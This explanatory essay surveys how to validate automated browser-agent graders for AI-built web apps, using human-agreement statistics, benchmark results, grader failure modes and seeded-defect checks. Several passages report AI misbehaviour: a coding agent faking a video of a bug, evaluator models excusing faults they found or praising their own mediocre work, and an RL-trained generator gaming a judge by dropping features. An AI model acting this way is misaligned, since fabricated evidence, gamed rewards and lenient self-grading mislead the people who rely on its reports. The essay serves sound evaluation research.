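To validate a browser agent that tests guesthouse sites, an evaluator could have the agent and several people follow the same workflows on a set of finished sites. The sites should come from different coding agents and include many broken ones, because the comparison can't show whether the browser agent detects faults if there are hardly any to find.

Human raters should not know which model built a site or what the automated grader or the other raters decided. Someone who has already read "Failed: the calendar doesn't open" may stop trying to open the calendar too early.

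At least two people should judge each item, so that the grader's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. If two careful people agree on 90% of steps, a grader that agrees with each of them on 88% is doing nearly as well as another person would.

How often people agree with each other depends heavily on their instructions. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared pairs of web applications and chose the better one or declared a tie. Without written criteria, they agreed on 65.0% of the pairs. Two annotators who had a tree of yes/no criteria for each request agreed on 92.0%. Criteria make people's verdicts more consistent, but an automated grader compared with those verdicts is then tested on matching the criteria as much as on matching anybody's preference. The experts who worked without criteria matched the preferences of the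 users who had made the requests on only 53.0% of the pairs.

An evaluator also has to choose how to count items that the grader or the person can't judge. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents that analyse biological images, a model and a cell biologist could each skip items. They agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both judged. The biologist also judged 163 items that the model had skipped, and marked 41% of these as failures, compared with 27% of the 922. If those 163 items counted as mismatches, agreement would fall to about 74%.

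An evaluator can compare the grader with people on verdicts for single steps, scores for whole applications, or rankings of coding agents. Step verdicts provide the most data and show exactly where the grader went wrong. Rankings are closest to what readers of a leaderboard want to know, but a validation with eight coding agents has only eight positions to compare.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

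Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a person passes a share a of the steps and the grader passes a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose 90% of steps truly pass and a person judges every step correctly. A grader that passes everything agrees with the person 90% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

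A second grader that passes every working step and rejects half of the broken ones agrees with the person 95% of the time. It passes 95% of the steps, so the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and kappa is 0.09 / 0.14, or about 0.64. This grader is far more useful than the first, although its raw agreement is only five points higher.

In *BIABench*, the model and the biologist agreed on 97% of the 221 items that mattered most, but kappa was only 0.52. The biologist failed just eight of these items, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 96%. The model caught four of the eight.

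The same raw agreement can also be a much better result. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests how reliably agents work with Skills, GPT-5.5's verdicts matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. When GPT-5.5 graded everything a second time, its two sets of verdicts differed from each other on 3.3% of decisions and from the human verdicts on 3.4% to 3.6%. Much of the disagreement with people may therefore be random variation in the grader.

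Many studies of generated software report only raw agreement. Without kappa or the share of items that passed, readers can't tell whether 90% agreement is good.

### Checks with fixed commands

Grading is easiest when the evaluator has specified exactly what to run and what the output should be. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested graders under these conditions in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*. Their benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects with prepared checks, such as running a program with certain input and comparing its output with an expected result. The grader runs the command, reads the output and gives 2 points for a pass, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if it fails to run.

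Fu and colleagues also trained their own grader, PRDJudge. They started with a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and trained it further on 911 records of a larger model's grading. They kept only records in which the larger model's score matched the human one. To test the graders, two people scored each check and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how often each grader gave exactly the same score, in percent:

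| Grader | Work by coding agents used in training | Work by new coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| PRDJudge | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B without the training | 70.5 | 55.5 |

People reached 95.8%. The training clearly helped the small model, which was a poor grader before it and afterwards matched or beat much larger models. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on familiar coding agents is too small to mean much with only 513 checks, but its 4.6-point lead on new agents, across 605 checks, is more convincing.

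These results depend on the fixed commands. When Fu and colleagues let coding agents choose their own interfaces, PRDJudge had to adapt each check to the finished program. The agents' scores moved closer together, and the researchers couldn't tell faults in the programs from PRDJudge's failures to adapt the checks. They recommend the fixed version for now. An evaluator testing guesthouse sites can't use fixed commands unless the owner's request specifies the interface.

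### Steps in a browser

The human study for Vibe Code Bench covers this harder case, in which the grader has to find its own way around each application. In March 2026, Tran and colleagues had three models build an application for each of six tasks from the benchmark. The 18 applications had 1,401 substeps to check. Two reviewers from a group of three tested each application by hand, following the same steps as the browser agent. The reviewers had practised on an example. They didn't know which model had built an application or how anyone else had scored it, and they couldn't see its code or console log.

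Four models then took turns controlling the browser agent, with one evaluation per application. The table shows how often each model matched the reviewers on single steps, in percent:

| Grader | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
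| GPT-5.2 | 48.0 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 |

The reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps, so three of the four models did only a little worse than another person would have.

The benchmark's score depends on whole workflows, but Tran and colleagues don't report how often the graders and reviewers agreed on those. If mismatches were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a reviewer would agree on every step of a ten-step workflow only about 23% of the time (0.864¹⁰), and two reviewers would do so 30% to 52% of the time. Mismatches probably cluster, because a grader that wrongly marks the login as broken will also mark the later steps as failed. Agreement on workflows could therefore be much higher than these estimates, but we can't tell how much higher from the step figures.

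GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers less often than a coin toss would have, which is about half the time, so random mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a cause, but the most likely one is that GPT-5.2 marked nearly every step as failed. A grader that marks every step as failed agrees with people only on the steps they failed, so if the reviewers failed about a third of the steps, its agreement would be close to 36%.

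Two details in the study fit this explanation. A run that doesn't return a complete verdict counts as a failure, so a model that often stopped early or gave its answer in the wrong form would appear to reject working software. GPT-5.2 cost $0.093 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cheaper tokens might explain some of the difference, but GPT-5.2 probably also did much less testing.

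GPT-5.2 was also an unusually strict judge in MiniAppBench. But it agreed with people on 87% to 90% of the checks in PRDBench, where it had commands to run rather than a website to explore, so it could evidently judge a result once it had one. The problem in Vibe Code Bench was probably in how it operated the browser or reported its verdicts, although confirming this would require the records of its runs.

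Other studies have also found high agreement. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes a grader for web front ends that runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The grader reads the source code, clicks through the page, takes screenshots and passes or fails each requirement. Human experts independently judged 130 of the same items and agreed with the grader on 94%. A sample of this size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 97%. The report doesn't give kappa, but it would be about 0.84 if about three quarters of the items passed, as they did for GLM-5's own projects.

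The grader in *ViBench*, another benchmark of generated applications, writes code to control the browser. It agreed with experts on 99% of 1,082 steps. No two reviewers in Vibe Code Bench agreed that often, so ViBench's steps may have left less room for interpretation. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), which tests agents that use ordinary Windows programs, a VLM judge reached a kappa of 0.87 against the consensus of two people on 518 intermediate goals.

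The GLM-5 grader disagreed with experts mostly about visual quality and seldom about function. FRONTALK similarly reports lower agreement on usability than on test cases. An evaluator can therefore rely more on a grader's verdict that the "Book" button works than on its verdict that the booking page is pleasant to use.

### Grading with and without running the software

A grader that operates an application can detect behavior that the code and a screenshot don't show, but it can also make mistakes in operating it. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on 49 applications built by Lovable. Its grader, AppEvalPilot, writes test cases from the request, carries them out with the mouse and keyboard, and marks each as passed, failed or uncertain. A model also scored the applications' code, and another evaluation scored the appearance of their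 screenshots. Three quality-assurance specialists tested each application by hand against its list of features.

The main comparison is how much each automated grader's score distribution overlapped with the specialists', where 1 means that both gave each score with the same frequency. The overlap was 0.96 for AppEvalPilot, 0.75 for the code scores and 0.55 for the screenshot scores.

Overlap is limited evidence of agreement because it ignores which application got which score. If people give five guesthouse sites 90 points and five others 50, a grader that swaps the two scores is wrong about every site but still has an overlap of 1. Overlap can show that a grader is generally too strict or too generous, but not whether it can distinguish the sites that work from those that don't.

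Bian and colleagues also compared scores for individual applications. AppEvalPilot's verdicts were right in 92% of test cases, and its application scores correlated with the specialists' feature scores at 0.85. On average, the code scores were 2.79 times as far from the specialists' scores as AppEvalPilot's were, and the screenshot scores were 3.34 times as far.

Even a high correlation can hide a constant error, since a grader that adds ten points to every score has a perfect correlation with the truth. There is some sign of this here. On average, the specialists passed 65% of the test cases and AppEvalPilot passed 74%. If AppEvalPilot got only about 8% of cases wrong but passed about 9 points more of them, nearly all its errors must have been false passes. (The figures don't quite add up, probably because of rounding or because some are averages over applications.)

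The comparison also favours AppEvalPilot because both it and the specialists tested features, while the other evaluations rated the quality of the code and the look of the page. Those ratings were poor substitutes for testing features, but they may still be adequate for their own purposes. All 49 applications came from a single service, so AppEvalPilot's accuracy may differ on other agents' work.

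*WebDevJudge* is less encouraging about graders that operate the software. Li and colleagues collected 654 pairs of web applications, each pair made for the same request, and had experts choose the better one or declare a tie. They then measured how often automated graders made the same choice:

| Grader | Match with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| A person comparing the two | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1 comparing the two | 70.3% |
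| GPT-4.1 scoring each separately | 60.9% |
| An agent testing each in use | 60.6% |

GPT-4.1 was the best model at comparing two applications, but it agreed with human judgments about 14 percentage points less often than a person did. Given the number of wins and ties, chance alone would produce about 38% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.5 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for the person. The agent that used the applications did no better than GPT-4.1, which was given the code and a screenshot.

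A separate test with 502 single features helps to explain this. UI-TARS-1.5, which operated the applications, and GPT-4.1, which only read the code, each judged 75.1% of the features correctly, but they made different mistakes. UI-TARS-1.5 produced more false fails, accepting only 70.3% of the features that worked, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 produced more false passes. Only 72.1% of the features it accepted worked, compared with 82.4% for UI-TARS-1.5.

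Li and colleagues also combined the two approaches by counting an interactive feature as working if either grader accepted it. When GPT-4.1 scored applications against the detailed criteria, this raised its agreement with the experts' choices from 65.0% to 66.2%, so testing the applications evidently added a little information.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well graders judge whether another agent completed its task, such as searching the web, editing files and databases, or using office programs. Some graders see only the record of what the agent did. Others can also search for information or inspect the resulting files, databases and documents. Across 516 attempts at 155 tasks, letting graders investigate in this way raised their average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72.

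F1 combines the share of accepted attempts that were right, P, with the share of right attempts that the grader accepted, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Like raw agreement, F1 can be high even for a careless grader. If half of the attempts are right, a grader that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. An average of 0.72 is therefore a modest result if right and wrong attempts are about equally common, as Shi and colleagues intended them to be in the file and database tasks. To limit costs, they tested only two models as interactive graders, GPT-5 mini at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models might do better. None of the tasks involved grading newly built software.

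These studies suggest that running the software helps when the grader can operate it reliably. UI-TARS-1.5 rejected nearly 30% of working features, which cancelled out much of the benefit. The newer models in Vibe Code Bench mostly did better, although GPT-5.2 was not a competent tester.

### How little a short ranking proves

Some validations check only whether the grader and people put the coding models in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

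ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 1.

A small example comes from Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), *SchemaGUI*. Five models had to lay out simple interfaces, such as calculators and login forms, from English and Chinese instructions. A program compared each layout with an exact reference:

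| Model | Score in English | Score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4 | 76.5 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-R1, so their rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. That would look impressive if one ranking came from people and the other from an automated grader.

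But five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, and five of those rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a random ranking would do this well about 4% of the time. A poor grader with some information about the models would do this well more often. For instance, three of the five are different sizes of the same model, and a grader could put them in the right order by assuming that bigger is better.

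The correlation also hides large differences in the scores. DeepSeek-R1 got 39.4 for document editors in English and 75.0 in Chinese, but its overall rank changed by only one place. Similarly, a grader could badly misjudge one kind of application and still produce nearly the right ranking.

The technical report on *GLM-5* gives a somewhat stronger result. Its automated grader's ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.857 with human experts' ranking, which a random ranking would reach less than 1% of the time. The grader can evidently distinguish strong models from weak ones. But assuming no ties, this correlation means the two rankings placed at least one model two or more positions apart, so the result is little help in choosing between two models with similar scores.

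### When a new model takes over the grading

Most of the graders in these studies are already old, and benchmarks don't always repeat the human study when they replace them. Vals AI, for example, changed Vibe Code Bench's grader in November 2026, so the published agreement of 86.4% applies only to the previous grader. Vals AI says it tracks larger rounds of human evaluation separately, and its public reporting covers internal checks of consistency and calibration.

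For clearly specified functions, an evaluator can reasonably expect a capable new model to grade about as accurately, on average, as the old one. Models from several companies agreed with people on roughly 85% to 95% of such checks, in tests that used different tasks and tools. Individual verdicts can still differ between models. In the study by Tran and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 agreed with the reviewers almost equally often, but they agreed with each other on only 87.8% of steps, so replacing one with the other would have changed about one verdict in eight.

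The two models also seem to have disagreed with people on many of the same steps. Each step has only two possible verdicts, so the models differ exactly when one matches the reviewer and the other doesn't. Each model disagreed with the reviewers on nearly 14% of steps, but the models differed from each other on only 12%, so both must have disagreed with the reviewer on about 7.5%. This figure is approximate because each reviewer tested only some of the applications. A newer model from the same company may therefore keep many of its predecessor's errors, although the reviewer may have been wrong on some of these steps. Krishnan reports that Vals AI originally let a workflow pass if 90% of its steps passed, because human testers agreed with each other at about that rate.

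Poor results don't necessarily apply to newer models either. GPT-5.2 failed as a browser tester, but GPT-5.5 came very close to people in *SkillForgeBench*, though on a different kind of task. The graders that fell well short of people in *WebDevJudge* date from 2025, and today's models may be better at choosing between two applications. Until someone tests them, there is little reason to treat their judgments of overall quality as equivalent to a person's, especially since people disagree with each other about overall quality.

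Checking a new grader is much cheaper than the original study because the evaluator can reuse the applications and the people's verdicts. At the current price of about $2 per application, regrading all 18 applications from the Vibe Code Bench study would cost around $36. Reviewers would also have to redo any steps that Vals AI has since changed.

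## How automated graders go wrong, and what reduces the errors

An automated grader might fail the guesthouse site because it never found the calendar, or pass it because it didn't notice a wrong price. Both errors count as mismatches in an agreement rate, but they have different causes, and a fix for false fails can produce more false passes.

### The tester fails and blames the software

Correctly failing an application takes more evidence than passing it, because the tester has to be fairly sure that no reasonable route works, rather than find one that does. A browser agent has usually tried only one route. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to upvote a post in a particular subreddit, or discussion forum. The agent never got beyond the home page, and a second attempt failed in almost the same way. After receiving a diagnosis that it hadn't seen enough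 of the site, the agent found the post and raised the count from 1,500 to 1,501, which showed that the button worked.

Their method, DiagEval, starts when a browser agent reports a failure. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the record of the run, decides which step to resume from and picks the likeliest cause. The cause determines what the agent tries next:

| Suspected cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|
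| The agent clicked the wrong thing | Reach the same goal by another action or route |
| The agent didn't see something, such as a closed menu | Scroll, open menus, look on other pages |
| The agent misinterpreted what happened | Try another route or repeat the steps |
| A slow network or other temporary fault interfered | Repeat the steps |

The agent carries out up to three follow-ups per round. If one succeeds, the software passes. Each failure raises a score p, which represents how strongly the evidence points to a fault in the software:

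new p = p / (p + (1 − p)γ)

The score p starts at 0.5, and the software fails the test once p reaches 0.7. The constant γ is 0.6 for another route, 0.5 for a wider search and 0.4 for a repetition. One failed repetition is enough to confirm the failure (p = 0.71), but it takes two failed alternative routes (p = 0.63, then 0.74). Hong and colleagues chose these constants by hand and don't treat p as a real probability.

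The tests covered 502 single features from WebDevJudge and 429 test cases from RealDevBench, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview operating the browser. The table shows the results before diagnosis and after up to two rounds of diagnosis. The false-pass figures are calculated from the published accuracy and error counts.

| | WebDevJudge, before | WebDevJudge, after | RealDevBench, before | RealDevBench, after |
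|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 81.6% |
| False fails | 114 | 46 | 132 | 50 |
| False passes | 37 | 63 | 18 | 29 |
| Cost per case | $0.07 | $0.15 | $0.11 | $0.23 |

The gain on RealDevBench is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of its cases work, and a grader that accepted everything would be nearly as accurate as DiagEval. Still, Cohen's kappa rises from about 0.28 to 0.49 there and from about 0.41 to 0.56 on WebDevJudge, so the diagnosis does more than make the grader accept more cases. Two rounds of diagnosis corrected 59.6% of the false fails on WebDevJudge, compared with 28.1% for two plain reruns. Using the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 as the browser agent, without diagnosis, gave an accuracy of only 74.1% at $0.40 per case.

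But DiagEval examines only failures, so it can't correct false passes, and it adds new ones. On WebDevJudge, it raised the share of broken features that the grader accepted from 17% to 28%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a leaderboard on which most features work, but the guesthouse owner, who is about to take real bookings, might prefer the stricter grader without DiagEval.

Retrying also won't help when the tester lacks information about what should happen. *GUITester* (2026) describes two false alarms in a test of ESPN's sports app. The tester reported a fault when a link labelled "UFC" opened a section called "MMA", although the UFC is a mixed martial arts (MMA) league. It also reported a fault because a video page had no article text.

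The remedy is to write down the expected behaviour. In *GUITestScape*, a benchmark of Android apps with known defects, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen may be right in one app and wrong in another. They gave their evaluator rules for each app, taken from its developers' bug reports, that describe correct behaviour without revealing the defect.

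Graders can also go wrong when a run exceeds its limit on time or actions. A timeout can make working software look broken in a test with a fixed workflow, and can hide faults in open-ended testing because the tester stops before reaching them. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 web applications for 95 planted defects. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found 37.9% of them within 100 actions and 72.6% within 300. Raising the limit to 500 added only 3.2 percentage points. The same model in a simpler harness still gained 10.5 points between 300 and 500 actions, so a limit that suits one tester may be too low for another. An evaluator can raise the limit until the results stop changing, and should record any remaining timeouts separately from software failures.

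### Defects that the tester explains away

A browser agent can also run into a defect and carry on. In one of Wang and colleagues' applications, clicking on "Alex John" in the inbox opened a conversation with Taylor, and the agent typed "Hello Taylor!" In another, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and the agent noted that it "works normally". When a dialog box stayed open after the agent created an item, the agent assumed this was for creating several items in a row.

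One reason, Wang and colleagues suggest, is that benchmarks for ordinary browsing assume that the application works, so an agent that gets an unexpected result treats it as its own mistake and tries again. Chen and colleagues also saw agents mistake defects in Android apps for their own errors. Retrying is useful when an agent is completing a task for someone, but it produces false passes when the agent is testing the application. For example, a guesthouse site whose form works only after two reloads could pass the workflow "book 3 to 5 May" because the agent kept reloading the page.

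One remedy is to let one part of the system operate the software and another decide whether the result is right. Chen and colleagues did this with two verifiers. One examines the screens for visual faults, and the other compares each action with its result. They added the verifiers to three agents without retraining them, and people then checked which defects the agents reported:

| Agent | Defects reported alone | Defects reported with the verifiers |
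|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.48% | 57.02% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.42% | 61.27% |
| Seed-1.8 | 40.55% | 70.97% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, evidently came across many defects that it didn't recognise. In Chen and colleagues' own evaluator, the verifiers judge each app against its written rules. If the verifiers also had those rules in this experiment, some of the gain may come from knowing the rules rather than from the separation.

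An easier precaution is to make the tester report every reload, repeated click or detour, even if it eventually finishes the workflow. A grader or a person can then decide whether a guest would have put up with them.

### Evidence that doesn't show the fault

Suppose the booking page shows "Your booking is confirmed" for two seconds and then returns to the calendar. A screenshot taken after three seconds doesn't show the confirmation, so the judge may fail a working site. If the brief message was an error, the judge may miss it and pass a broken site.

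Taking several screenshots makes this less likely. *ReLook* (2025), which trains a model to write web pages, takes three, for example when the page has loaded and one and two seconds later, and a judge scores them together. The judge can still miss a message that appears and disappears between two screenshots, but a script that records every DOM change would catch it. The opposite error is mistaking a half-loaded page for a visual defect, and Chen and colleagues found that coding agents that kept observing the screen were less likely to make it. There is little evidence on how many grader errors come from timing.

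Some faults never appear on the screen where the tester triggers them. In one of Wang and colleagues' applications, which imitates a cloud storage service, a new storage area called "far-demo-bucket" appears correctly in the list, but the activity log on another page records a different name. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 50.0% of these distant defects, compared with 74.7% of those visible on the same screen. The difference is uncertain because there were only eight distant defects, but most of the other agents also did worse on them. A workflow can reduce the problem by specifying where else to look. For instance, after a guest books, the tester could open the owner's list of bookings and compare the dates.

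A judge that reads source code has different blind spots. It might see a function called `save_booking` and conclude that the site saves bookings, although the button never calls the function. In WebDevJudge, a model that read the code accepted too many broken features. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, found the opposite error. They had Claude Opus 4.7 look for bugs in 102 web applications in three ways:

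| Method | Average share of known bugs found | Average share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Write and run Playwright scripts | 42.57% | 38.30% |
| Control the mouse and keyboard | 32.94% | 27.83% |
| Read the code only | 35.87% | 10.60% |

Reading the code found a fair number of the bugs, but nine out of ten reports were wrong or matched no known bug. Hong and colleagues explain that the model reported possible defects that didn't appear when the application ran. The two studies' results probably differ because they set different tasks. A model asked whether a feature works can find code that seems to provide it, while a model asked to find bugs can nearly always find something suspicious. In both cases the remedy is to require evidence from the running application, as WebCompass does, and to use the code mainly to explain a failure.

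The grader should also collect this evidence itself. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer danluu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced an interface bug. Codex named a change and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before it and failing after it. But when danluu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, it turned out that Codex had faked the video by building an artificial browser environment that imitated the bug. A grader that scored the video could not have detected this.

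### Faults that the judge notices and excuses

An automated tester can find real faults and still approve the work. Anthropic described this problem in a March 2026 engineering post by Prithvi Rajasekaran about agents that build complete applications over several hours. In early runs, Claude, acting as the tester, found real faults but talked itself into deciding that they weren't a big deal and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed less obvious bugs.

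Rajasekaran separated the builder from the evaluator because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was mediocre. The separation didn't remove the leniency, since the evaluator was also a model and tended to rate other models' work generously. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

Rajasekaran corrected the evaluator mostly by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and changing the instructions to prevent them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable. For visual design, the evaluator also received examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to Rajasekaran's and made them more consistent from one version to the next.

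Two rules made faults harder to excuse. First, the builder and the evaluator agreed before each stage on what the finished part had to do. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. Second, each general quality, such as functionality or visual design, had a minimum score, and the stage failed if any score fell below its minimum, so an attractive screen couldn't make up for a button that did nothing.

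When a single agent built the game program, the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone, because the full system also had a planning agent. A later project, a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, provides more direct evidence. The evaluator reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without capturing any sound.

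Some faults still got through, including awkward layouts and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tried. The post gives no error rates. If a developer edits the instructions until the evaluator agrees with their own judgments on a few projects, it may work better on those projects than on others. To check for this, the developer could set aside some labelled projects and test the evaluator on them only after finishing the edits.

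### How many known defects testers find

To measure missed faults, researchers need software whose defects they already know. Three studies from 2026 provide this. The table shows the tester that found the most defects in each:

| Study | Software | Best tester | Defects found | Reports counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, November | 20 web applications, 95 planted defects | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 31.2% |
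| Hong and colleagues, September | 102 web applications built by an agent, with the bugs it left in them | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.57% | 38.30% |
| Chen and colleagues, May, later updated | 61 Android apps, 508 defects from public bug reports | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.02% | about 89% |

The last figure follows from the published F1 score of 69.44%. The three rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different software and models and counted correct reports differently. Chen and colleagues also gave their testers tasks that led them towards the affected features, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs only the application.

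Only 31.2% of the tester's reports on GUITAR-Bench matched planted defects, but some of the others described real faults that the applications already had. Wang and colleagues audited 20 of the unmatched reports and found that 11 described real defects. If this sample is typical, about 31% of all the tester's reports were false alarms. Weaker testers did much worse. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the simple harness found 27.4% of the planted defects, and by the same calculation, about 85% of its reports were false alarms.

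In the 102 web applications, many models could tell that something was wrong without identifying the bugs. GPT-5.4 rejected 93.67% of the faulty applications but found only 17.58% of the bugs on average. The published rates imply that 79 of the 102 applications had known bugs and 23 had none, and that GPT-5.4 rejected 19 of those 23. Its verdicts were correct for 76.5% of the applications, slightly below the 77.5% that a grader would have achieved by rejecting every application. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 83.3%, but it also rejected 12 of the 23. Some of the 23 may have had undiscovered bugs, since models found a substantial number that human testers had missed.

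Testers usually reached the faulty part of the app but often failed to recognise the fault. In GUITestScape, coding agents on average reached the relevant part of the app in 93.72% of cases and exposed the defect in 85.72%, but reported it in only 51.36%. In GUITAR-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 running in the simple harness recognised 61.5% of the defects it exposed and found 42.1% of all the defects. When it ran in Claude Code, it recognised 87.3% of those it exposed. Better checking, such as working out beforehand what each action should do, would therefore help more than extra clicking.

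Repeated runs also help, but each extra run adds less. GLM-5.3-Flash found 24.7% of the planted defects in an average run and 45.3% in four runs combined. Its single runs ranged from 18.9% to 31.6%, so one run isn't enough to compare testers reliably. Combining different models helped less than choosing a better tester. The six models in the simple harness found 53 defects together, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 on its own. Every tester in the main comparison missed the same 18 defects.

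The testers had to work out for themselves what to do and what to expect, so these rates don't apply directly to a grader that is given a workflow. The results are more relevant to evaluators that make their own plans, and to faults that a workflow doesn't mention.

### Seeded defects as a routine check

An evaluator can check any grader by planting defects for it to find. Programmers check their tests the same way, which they call mutation testing. Evilution, a mutation testing tool for Ruby, makes small changes to a program's code and runs its tests. If the tests still pass after a change that should have broken something, they have a gap. Dementyev and colleagues include user-interface mutation testing among their techniques for black-box evaluations.

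For the guesthouse, the evaluator could start with a site that people have confirmed works and make copies with one defect each. One copy might lose the booking after a reload, another might show the wrong dates as free, and a third might lack the cancel button. Other copies should have harmless changes, such as a button labelled "Reserve" instead of "Book". The evaluator then runs the grader on all the copies without telling it which are broken, and counts its false passes on the broken copies and its false fails on the harmless ones.

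It is hard to plant a defect that produces a visible symptom. Wang and colleagues started with 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source projects and had a model identify recurring faults in a sample of them. The model then introduced these faults into new applications and wrote a short script to expose each one. Their pipeline ran the script on the clean and the altered application, and kept the defect only if the expected symptom appeared in the altered one. People then checked 103 defects and rejected eight. The pipeline also reran the scripts after combining several defects in one application, because one fault can hide another.

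The resulting error rates can help to interpret a score. If the grader accepts a share a of working features and a share b of broken ones, and passes a share s of the features on a new site, then the share that really work is about

w = (s − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of working features and 30% of broken ones. If it passes 60% of the features on a new site, only about 46% of them work. This estimate assumes that the new site's faults are as easy to notice as the defects planted to test the grader. The test also needs enough planted defects. A grader that catches 18 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

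Planted defects are usually small changes to software that otherwise works, but coding agents often leave out whole features. An evaluator should therefore remove some features entirely and break some permissions, since missing features and broken permissions were the most common problems in Vibe Code Bench. Once the altered copies exist, repeating the check takes little work whenever the grader's model or instructions change.

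### Graders that agents learn to satisfy

A grader's errors matter more in reinforcement learning, where the coding model also learns from attempts that scored well only because the grader made a mistake. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model that generated interactive web pages could raise its interaction scores by simplifying the design or leaving out features when a VLM judge that tested the pages was the only source of reward. The pages kept a few interactions that were easy to verify, and the judge's scores were insensitive to the loss of visual quality.

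The researchers added a second judge that compares each page with a well-designed reference page. It subtracts points if the new page is clearly worse in layout, visual hierarchy or completeness, but gives no bonus if the new page is better. This discourages the model from stripping the page down without rewarding it for endless decoration.

Other projects combine several kinds of evidence. *WebVibe* (2026) uses the reward

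R = g × (0.5F + 0.5V)

where F is the share of functional checks that pass, V is the visual similarity to reference images, and g is 1 if the page renders properly and 0 if it doesn't. *ReLook* similarly gives no reward if any required screenshot is invalid. During its training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%. These rules stop a model from earning points with code that only looks plausible, but a plain page with few features can still satisfy them.

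A model in training can exploit a reward even when the reward closely matches human ratings. In *WebGen-R1* (2026), three developers rated 101 websites, and their scores correlated with the training reward at 0.762. The reward therefore accounts for about 58% of the variation in the ratings, which leaves room for a model to raise its reward without improving its websites. Researchers should repeat the human ratings on pages made after training, when the model may have learned to exploit the reward's weaknesses. If they then correct the reward, they also have to grade the older models again. *CogEvol* (2026), which covers slides and interactive pages for teaching, follows this rule and never compares scores from different versions of its reward.

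There is little evidence of visual scores rising while people see no improvement. One of the closest examples is an informal one from Anthropic's web design experiments, which involved no training. The builder revised each site 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's criticism. The scores generally improved, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The builder could also see the criteria, and their wording influenced its designs. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" unintentionally made the sites look more alike.

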